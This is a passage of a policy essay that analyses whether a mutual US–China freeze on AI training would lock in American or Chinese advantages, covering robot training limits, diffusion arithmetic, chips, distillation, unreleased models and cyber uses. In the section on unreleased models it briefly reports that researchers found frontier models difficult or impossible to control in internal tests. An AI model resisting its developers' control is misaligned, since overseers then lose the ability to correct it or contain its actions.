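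A freeze on training could also speed up the adoption of AI. The simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues describe would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Suppose a company had been using 60 percent of its chips for research and training and 40 percent for customers. It could then serve two and a half times as much demand, and would probably cut its prices to attract more business. American companies don't sell their best models in China, so this would mainly help firms elsewhere, including in the United States.

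The table shows whether four activities could go on under each kind of limit.

| What the limit covers | Fine-tuning | Business use | Industrial data collection | Robot training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Yes, up to 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with approval above 10²² |
| Superintelligence only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan A | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably, but with limits on new robots |
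| All AI research | Routine cases at most | Yes, with existing products | Yes | Very little |
| Release of new models | Yes, on existing models | Yes, with existing models | Yes | Yes |
| New AI chips or data centres | Yes, while chips last | Yes, but with little room to grow | Yes | Yes, while chips last |

None of these limits would stop a factory from filming its production line or recording what its machines do. A country could therefore spend a long freeze building up industrial data and have much more to train on when the freeze ended.

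### Robot models under a training limit

Robots are the hard case for premise 4. An office can adopt AI by subscribing to an existing model, but a robot that handles unfamiliar objects usually needs a model trained on movements. A freeze that stopped that training would also stop diffusion in the part of the economy where China has the strongest claim to an advantage.

Most robot models fall below the strictest limit in the MIRI draft. Epoch AI found that the largest ones typically used about 1 percent as much training computation as frontier models in other fields. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained π0.5 with about 6 × 10²² operations, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 took about 6 × 10²³. But the leading robot models are now close to the draft's limit. A video model adapted for robots took 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Epoch AI's trend for the leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year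 and passed 10²⁴ in early 2025.

Some of these figures overstate what the treaty would count. Epoch AI gives PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 robot system, the same figure as PaLM, the language model inside it, so nearly all of that computation went into the language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a 2025 review, says most practitioners are likely to start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task. If the pretrained model predated the treaty, the draft would count only their own training, but the lower limit of 10²³ would then apply.

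The new training can take very little compute. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a more recent survey, lists a robot model called VLA-Adapter that took eight hours to train on one chip. Even an H100 running at full speed could perform only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, less than 1/300 of the level that requires approval.

Approval could be a bigger obstacle than the limit. A run above 10²² operations would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, so each country could veto many of the other's larger robot models. Each government would have an obvious reason to find safety problems in the other's best robots. The developer would also have to disclose its code and data to the coalition's technical staff and use only methods on an approved list.

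The draft also leaves some doubt about which robot models are acceptable. It encourages research on "robotics for specific tasks" and lets the coalition exempt safe activities, such as self-driving vehicles, from the training limits. A model that only picks parts out of a bin is clearly for a specific task, but developers increasingly want one model that can do almost any job a person describes. A regulator could treat such a model as a narrow tool, because it only moves a robot, or as general-purpose AI, because it has to understand nearly any instruction.

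If regulators allowed such models, developers could probably improve them considerably without much more computation. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained the models in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements. In experiments with about 20,000 of those hours, adding data reduced the models' errors more than increasing their size from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters. Xiaomi's researchers conclude that the amount of data may be the main bottleneck at this scale. An existing open-weight language and vision model labelled the whole collection in about two weeks, and it would still be available under a freeze.

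Xiaomi's method gives less support to the idea that China's robots give it a unique source of data. Its staff collected the 100,000 hours of data with cameras and handheld grippers, not robots. Any country could pay people to do this, although low wages and a large electronics industry make it easier in China.

Existing general models also have unused value for robots. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected robots to a Chinese open-weight model with 552 billion parameters, far more than most robot models have. They left the large model unchanged and trained only a separate part that turns the model's representations of images and instructions into movements. With ten demonstrations of each task, the system succeeded 87.8 percent of the time on one set of simulated tasks. A version based on a model with two billion parameters succeeded 85.6 percent of the time with 50 demonstrations.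 On a real robot, the large version plugged in a charger in nine out of ten attempts, compared with four out of ten for the small one.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and the large version needed four expensive chips instead of one. But the experiment shows how robots could keep improving for years under a freeze, as developers learned to use existing general models. It also suggests that a freeze would hold robotics back to some degree. If moving from a small general model to a large one helps this much, the stronger models that a freeze prevents would probably have helped too.

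It is unclear how much newer frontier models would have helped robotics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics as "only weakly coupled" to frontier models today, because older models are good enough at recognising objects and understanding commands. *ScaleVLA*, which came out three months later, casts some doubt on this. The essay also suggests that a sufficiently capable future model might control robots itself, or build simulations so realistic that developers would need little real-world data. But ameliakmichael, who wrote the essay, thinks it quite possible that robots will need slow, tedious data collection however much frontier models improve, and notes that coding agents haven't yet transformed robotics.

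There are early signs that general AI models could control robots without robotics training. Anthropic reports that a chat model with no such training can, on a good run, slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze or put a plate on a stove. Frontier models still can't control a humanoid without a separate model trained for movement, but newer ones do better than older ones. A freeze would stop this progress but leave ordinary robot training mostly intact. American companies have the best general models and might otherwise have used them to offset China's larger stock of robots and data, so a freeze could lock in a Chinese advantage in robotics.

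### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a country's gain from AI equals the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its work that uses AI. A leader has models of quality 1.0 and uses AI in 20 percent of its work, a share that grows by 3 percentage points a year. A follower has models of quality 0.8 and uses AI in 12 percent of its work, but its share grows by 6 points a year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

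The leader starts with a gain of 20 (1.0 × 20) and the follower with 9.6 (0.8 × 12). Each year the leader adds 3 and the follower adds 4.8 (0.8 × 6). If a freeze keeps the quality gap fixed, the follower closes the 10.4 difference at 1.8 a year and catches up in about 5.8 years.

The other cases change one or two of the assumptions. The follower might reach the limit at once, through more efficient training or distillation, so both countries have models of quality 1.0. Without a freeze, the leader's model quality might grow by 15 percent a year relative to the follower's. Or the two countries might have equal models while the follower's share grows by only 3 points a year, like the leader's. The table gives the follower's gain as a percentage of the leader's.

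| | Start | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | Follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, quality gap fixed | 48% | 83% | 96% | 115% | 123% | After 5.8 years |
| Freeze, follower reaches the limit at once | 60% | 103% | 120% | 144% | 154% | After 2.7 years |
| No freeze, leader's relative quality grows 15% a year | 48% | 54% | 48% | 28% | 15% | Never |
| Freeze, equal models, follower adopts no faster | 60% | 72% | 77% | 84% | 88% | After 29 years |

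A freeze affects the result by stopping the quality gap from widening. Without one, the follower in this example reaches at most 56 percent of the leader's gain, after about two years, and then loses ground even though it is adopting AI twice as fast. The leader's relative quality could grow much more slowly than 15 percent a year and the follower would still never draw level, as long as the rate stayed above about 1.5 percent. This is because small improvements in quality compound, while adoption has an upper limit.

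Whether a freeze helps or hurts the leader depends on how the gap between leader and follower would otherwise have changed. If the gap would have widened, the freeze deprives the leader of that extra advantage. If it would have stayed the same, the freeze makes no difference to the leader's relative position. The freeze locks in the leader's advantage only if the follower would otherwise have closed the gap.

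The terms of the freeze matter for the same reason. A limit at the level of the leader's current models would let the follower train up to that level, and the follower might then need only about 2.7 years. Plan A has a similar effect because it deliberately spreads research and capability. The MIRI draft sets its limit below the models that both countries already have, so the follower couldn't legally catch up by training new models, and the gap would change less. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead as a cost of their treaty. The United States would give up the larger lead it might have built, but a low limit would protect its existing lead better than a high one.

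The follower's speed of adoption matters just as much. If both countries have equally good models and their use of AI grows at the same rate, the follower stays behind until both use AI in all their work, which takes 29 years. If the quality gap stays fixed, the follower can catch up only if the share of its work that uses AI grows by at least 4.4 percentage points a year, about one and a half times the leader's rate. Surveys don't yet show China's intensity of use growing that much faster than that of the United States, so anyone who applies this argument to China has to assume it.

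### How long the freeze lasts and how far adoption can go

The proposed pauses differ in length. Lifland and colleagues mean their simplest pause to last only until better rules are ready. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, and its designers think people can postpone superintelligence but not avoid it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues allow for a pause of decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the parties would review the treaty every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice. A country that found itself losing would have regular chances to reconsider.

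In the example with a fixed gap, a one-year freeze raises the follower from 48 to only 63 percent of the leader's gain. A five-year freeze brings it almost level, but if the leader's relative quality grows by 15 percent a year once the freeze ends, the follower falls back to 88 percent after a year. After a ten-year freeze, the follower is 15 percent ahead, but it loses this lead within two years of the freeze ending. It would keep the lead longer if it had used the freeze to prepare, for example by building up data or training researchers.

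A very long freeze can favour the leader again. The follower's share of work using AI reaches 100 percent after 14.7 years, when the leader's share is 64 percent and still growing. Because its models are better, the leader catches up after 20 years and finishes 25 percent ahead. The follower's advantage from faster adoption is temporary unless the leader stops adopting or the follower gets better models.

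No existing model can do all of a country's work, so the real ceiling is lower. If frozen models were useful for only half of all work, the follower would be ahead for less than a year. If they were useful for less than about 47 percent, it would run out of suitable work before catching up. Lower ceilings considerably weaken the case for diffusion, and a freeze makes them more likely, since new models are one of the main ways AI becomes useful for more kinds of work.

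This strengthens the main objection to premise 4, that a freeze would leave some firms waiting for more reliable models. If a freeze halved the growth of adoption in both countries, the follower would need twice as long to catch up. But some organizations might adopt faster. For example, a hospital that had spent a year testing a model would know that nothing better was about to replace it. Engineers would also keep finding new uses for the frozen models, as they are doing with robots. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but adoption would probably slow somewhat once firms had taken up the easier uses.

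The calculation simplifies adoption, model quality and the value of work. Adoption usually slows as the remaining firms become harder to persuade, rather than growing by the same number of percentage points each year. A single figure for quality is too simple because a weaker model does some jobs nearly as well as a stronger one and others not at all. The value of an hour of work also varies, so spreading AI through half of a country's factories could raise output more or less than spreading it through half of its offices.

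Drawing level also means only that the follower's gains match the leader's in a single year. The follower has gained less in every year until then, and under a freeze with a fixed gap, its total gains since the freeze began take another 5.8 years to match the leader's. The leader could have invested its larger early gains in the meantime. The calculation covers only advantages that grow with the share of work using AI, so it excludes most military uses and the benefits of controlling computing power or holding better unreleased models.

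## Which advantages a freeze could still lock in

A freeze could preserve some American advantages even if Ding is right about diffusion. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, and they hold strong models that they have not released. Some uses of AI, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, need only a few copies of a good model. The case that a freeze locks in little leaves out these advantages because it is based only on a gap in model quality, which China could offset by using its models more widely. A freeze could also preserve China's lead in industry.

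### Chips for running models

Diffusion needs chips as well as willing users, because a model performs a large computation for every answer it gives. A halt to training would free chips to serve users in both countries, but a country that started with ten times as many chips as the other would keep that advantage.

The United States has roughly ten times as much total computing power as China, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander also cites projections from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent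 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Planned spending also favours American companies. On average, each of the four American companies that planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 would spend about nine times Alibaba's planned annual amount. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to emphasise such figures, but the estimates roughly agree.

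Whether a shortage of chips slows diffusion depends on how heavily people use AI. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations for a million tokens, which might be a day's use for someone who often asks a chatbot about long documents. An Nvidia H100 running at a fifth of its full speed could do this in five minutes. Running day and night, one chip could serve almost 300 such people, so 100 million of them would need about 350,000 chips. If each person's agents used 50 million tokens a day instead, the same 100 million people would need more than 17 million chips. China can probably manage 350,000 chips, but 17 million would strain even the United States.

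In a chip shortage, AI could still spread to most Chinese offices but be used only lightly there. This is a serious problem for applying Ding's theory to a freeze, because the theory gives more weight to how intensively a technology is used than to how many people use it. Factories would suffer less, because the small models that inspect phone casings need a fraction of the computing power.

Cheaper models would help Chinese offices too, but probably not enough. Suppose a Chinese model needs a fifth as much computation per answer as an American one, a rough estimate based on the difference in price. With a tenth of the chips, China could then produce half as many answers as the United States. But it has four times as many people, so each would get an eighth as many answers as an American. The true figure could be lower, because some of the price difference probably comes from thinner profit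 margins.

The chip lead may not last as long as the freeze. The United States and China both have to replace their AI chips every few years. Alexander says that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, which is also how long Plan A would delay superintelligence. Anthropic sees little evidence that China will succeed. Chinese manufacturers can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they can't yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. But a freeze that also restricted research on better chips would make catching up easier, because Nvidia's designs would stop improving while Huawei tried to match them.

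A freeze with good inspections might protect the American chip lead over China better than export controls do now. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Inspectors checking a freeze would need to know where such chips were, and Alexander points out that the location tags that would help governments monitor an international pause would also make smuggling much easier to stop.

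Chinese negotiators would presumably notice this and ask to buy chips legally in return. The United States might be more willing to agree if neither country could use the chips to train frontier models. But the sales would quickly shrink the chip lead. Alexander cites an estimate that allowing direct sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in new computing power from between 10-fold and 30-fold to about twofold. So a freeze would lock in this advantage only if export controls stayed in place.

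### Closed models

American companies keep their best models closed and don't sell them in China. A Chinese insurer has to use a Chinese model or get around the restrictions, while an American insurer can choose whichever model is best. A freeze with a low limit would preserve this existing difference.

In an October interview, Bessent said that Chinese models were "not as powerful as the U.S. models" but perhaps 80 or 90 percent as powerful (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). This is an official's rough impression, and no single percentage could describe the gap well. An insurer using the models to process claims would hardly notice the gap in simple cases but might notice it a great deal in complicated ones.

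Distillation could narrow the gap even under a freeze. Suppose a Chinese developer collects ten million answers from an American model, each 1,000 tokens long, and trains its own model on them. If the Chinese model uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the training takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a quarter of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. A regulator might still forbid the training run as research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but inspectors would have trouble telling it from a bank's fine-tuning.

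A freeze would also give a developer more time to copy American models by training its own model on their answers. At present it has to collect new answers whenever an American company releases a better model, but under a freeze the American models would stay the same for years. American companies could use those years to improve their defences. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal and to make it easier for companies to share information about it. Even with poor defences, a model trained on another model's answers is usually still somewhat worse than the original, so some of the advantage from closed models would probably remain.

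Many American firms run Chinese open-weight models, so they depend on access too. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. A freeze would make any such change less harmful to American firms, because the models they had already downloaded would not fall behind newer ones.

### Models that companies have not released

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI usually cover only public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that people had tried to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

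Mills relies on more than two dozen sources, but they don't say how much stronger the models are at ordinary work. Results in mathematics may exaggerate the difference, since a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Outsiders know less about what Chinese laboratories are holding back. Those laboratories have fewer chips for training, so they probably have less in reserve.

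A freeze on new training needs a rule for models that companies have already trained. That rule could change the American lead more than the exact training limit does.

| What companies may do with their unreleased models | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Sell them to anyone outside China | Grows in offices and software |
| Use them only inside the company | Grows in science and AI research, but not much in ordinary firms |
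| Supply them only to the government | Grows in military and cyber uses |
| Lock them away or delete them | Stays at the gap between public models |
| Share them with Chinese developers | Mostly disappears |

In the earlier calculation, a follower with weaker models overtook the leader by adopting AI faster. The leader could reverse that result by selling models it had not yet released. If the models it released at the start of the freeze were more than a quarter better than its public ones, the follower would never catch up, even after it used AI in all its work.

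Safety fears would be the main reason for a freeze, and people fear unreleased models most. Mills reports that researchers have found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some employees want training to stop altogether. Governments that agreed to a freeze because of these fears would be unlikely to let companies sell the same models to insurers.

A freeze might still allow AI companies to use their models internally. According to Mills, some people see this as a solution, with outsiders getting products for business, science and mathematics instead of access to the models. A drug company could then buy a promising molecule without using the model that designed it. This would preserve an American advantage that depends very little on diffusion, at least until the molecule has to go through trials. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that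 "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which suggests that inspectors would want to restrict internal use as well.

The date of a freeze could matter as much as its terms. If governments announced a freeze six months ahead, developers would have that time to finish the largest training runs they could, and American companies have many more chips for this. The resulting models would also become more attractive to steal, because no one could legally train a replacement. A single theft could then give China much of the advantage that the treaty was supposed to lock in.

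### Military and cyber uses

The military advantage is the hardest one for diffusion to offset. Running an excellent model in one building won't raise a country's productivity much, but it may let the country break into a rival's power grid. Anthropic expects such abilities to spread quickly within armed forces. It says that when a new model is better at choosing targets, finding software flaws or coordinating drones, a government can field it "in weeks, not years".

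A small gap between two countries' models could matter in cyberattacks. Suppose both countries use the same software. The leader's model finds 300 flaws in it, and the follower's finds 250, including 240 of the same ones. Each country secretly fixes the flaws it knows about on its own computers. The leader then has 60 flaws it can still use against the follower, which has only 10 to use in return. The follower's model finds 83 percent as many flaws as the leader's, but the follower has only a sixth as many it can use to attack.

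Anthropic's evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had a fully automatic Gatling gun. If a freeze had begun that week, the United States would have kept its advantage in cybersecurity for as long as Chinese developers couldn't train or copy an equivalent model.

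China would probably not have stayed so far behind for long, since CAISI's comparison of cyber abilities implies that it is only about four months behind. Under a freeze with a high limit, China could openly train an equivalent model, and even a weaker model can find more flaws if it runs for longer. Old software also has fewer flaws left as both sides fix them, though programmers keep writing new software that contains more.

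Defence also depends on diffusion, because a country that finds 300 flaws is no safer until its hospitals, water companies and local governments install the repairs. If half of them don't, the follower can use all 250 of the flaws it found against that half. Bessent said in his October interview that the United States should put more effort into resilience and defence instead of concentrating on the "hard scramble to the frontier". A freeze would give slow organisations time to catch up, which could reduce both sides' advantage in attack.

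Anthropic's "weeks, not years" claim is also more believable for cyberattack than for weapons. A military can update the software on its existing drones, but it needs years to build a large fleet and train people to use it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has been buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In a long war, a country with slightly worse software but far more drones might do better than its rival. A freeze could therefore most plausibly lock in an American advantage in espionage and cyberattack, not in military power as a whole.

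### Foreign customers and standards

A company that sells the best model can attract customers around the world, and some will stay even after a rival catches up. A Brazilian bank that has tested an American model for a year and trained its staff to use it would have to repeat much of that work to switch. If many banks choose the same model, software companies build their products around it, which makes it still more attractive. If a freeze were imposed while American models had most of the world's customers, American companies could keep their lead in sales long after rivals had matched the quality of their models.

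American companies would also stop paying for frontier training, the most expensive part of their business. They could use the money to lower prices, build data centres abroad or reward their shareholders. Leading-sector theorists would call this a prolonged monopoly profit.

For many customers, though, Chinese models are already good enough. *2028* describes a scenario in which Chinese companies win over much of the developing world with cheap data centres and second-tier models that customers can run on their own premises. Leavy (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks this is already happening, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. Download counts exaggerate use, but they suggest that many developers know how to work with Qwen, which can also keep customers loyal.

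A freeze would probably make price more important, because American companies could no longer win back customers by releasing a better model every few months. That would help Chinese companies, provided they had enough chips to serve foreign customers. In Anthropic's scenario, they can export their older chips only because they meet part of the demand at home with American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent abroad. If export controls held, Chinese companies might have to choose between serving foreign customers and serving offices in China.

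American companies could respond with their own open-weight models, and a freeze would still let them publish models they had already trained. Revell (2026) reported in September, in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, that Bessent had urged Congress to support such models. Once a foreign bank has one, however, Washington can't cut off the bank's access, and the developer may earn nothing from its use. Foreign users would become familiar with American tools and standards, but the United States would give up revenue and control.

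### Could a freeze lock in China's industrial lead?

A freeze could also lock in an advantage for China. Alexander thinks the United States is far ahead in computing power and therefore in models, while China is most likely to win in applications, especially manufacturing. In his account, Chinese planners accept that their models may be one or two years behind, but expect to win anyway if American AI answers questions in a data centre while theirs runs robots, drones and missiles.

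Alexander sees one large weakness in the plan. If American models reach superintelligence while Chinese ones are still approaching it, China's advantage in robots and drones will look much less impressive. A freeze would remove that weakness by stopping progress in models, the American strength that could make up for a shortage of factories. Meanwhile, Chinese companies would keep installing robots and recording what the robots do. This conclusion follows fairly directly from Alexander's account, though he doesn't draw it himself.

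Better models might offset China's industrial lead in several ways. They might control robots without the special training data that Chinese factories can supply. They might design factories that need fewer parts and workers, or discover materials and drugs valuable enough to pay for large numbers of imported machines. Anthropic expects a lead in frontier AI to extend to semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. A freeze would delay any such advances for both countries, but the United States has more to lose from the delay if it would otherwise have made them first.

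Making a breakthrough first might not be enough to secure an advantage. Alexander also says that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model that can operate any robot, and Chinese developers match it eight months later. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States and makes most of the world's humanoids, so it could soon be using the technology more widely. In that case, a freeze would protect the United States from a breakthrough that would have helped China more.

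The reverse lock-in argument therefore depends on a long American lead as well as fast progress. Alexander estimates that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, and Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls. Public models are now only about half a year apart. If a longer lead is available, the United States would lose a lot by accepting a freeze, and its industry might well be permanently weaker than it would otherwise have been. If the gap would have stayed at six months, the United States would lose much less.

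China's industrial lead also has causes that have little to do with AI, such as its suppliers, its technicians and decades of investment. The lead would survive most AI agreements and might survive a good deal of frontier progress. The United States could narrow it during a freeze by buying more robots and training more people to install them, though one obstacle is its own restrictions on importing Chinese robots.

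### What officials, companies and commentators think

The Trump administration has treated slowing down as a way of losing to China. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on 12 September 2026, Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Bessent had said in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes a stronger claim from September, that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race.

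Bessent dismissed a pause that month, but a few weeks later, when Axios asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." He said he wanted "safe acceleration". On 10 November he announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments will share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents. But Bessent did not commit to slowing American development, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

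These objections mostly concern a slowdown that China doesn't join. Bessent said the Chinese wouldn't pause, and Trump told CBS in November that he didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind a country without any. Even if both are right, that has little bearing on a freeze that bound both countries, with inspectors to enforce it. Leavy calls a slowdown a gift to China, but he is attacking Amodei's plan, which would start with American companies and add China later if possible.

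Amodei doesn't want a freeze either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and need not sacrifice the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety and to keep its export controls.

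In its May paper, Anthropic uses the phrase "lock in" when calling on governments to stop chip smuggling, remote use of restricted chips and distillation, so that Chinese developers fall further behind while American ones continue. A freeze differs because the leader has to stop as well. Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption but accepts much of the case for diffusion. It says China could gain advantages that outweigh the difference in quality if it put slightly weaker models to use faster and more effectively.

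Alexander calculates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. This is a good answer to people who said those laws would lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a freeze, which would stop such training runs completely. Alexander also allows that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, as a freeze would, might one day make the Chinese threat a relevant objection.

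Advocates of a mutual halt disagree about who would benefit. Scher and colleagues think avoiding superintelligence is worth losing the American lead. The campaign group PauseAI, which Alexander quotes, expects China to want a treaty that guarantees other countries will stop too. Neither position depends on diffusion, but PauseAI's prediction would be more convincing if a freeze also left China free to pursue the industrial uses of AI it cares about most.

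Beijing has not welcomed the idea so far. After Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). This is weak evidence of how China would treat a real offer, because Guo was responding to American executives, one of whom had presented Chinese leadership in AI as a danger to the United States. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was more encouraging in November, when he said that no challenge could be resolved without cooperation, though he didn't endorse a pause.

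A freeze could make the American lead permanent, so the more chips and unreleased models the United States would keep, the less reason China has to sign. American officials often assume that a lead makes China willing to negotiate, which may be true of talks about testing or incidents. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic similarly thinks talks will go best if the American lead is large. In negotiations over a freeze, China could demand legal access to chips, a limit high enough for its developers to catch up, or the destruction of unreleased models. Each of these would reduce what the freeze locks in.
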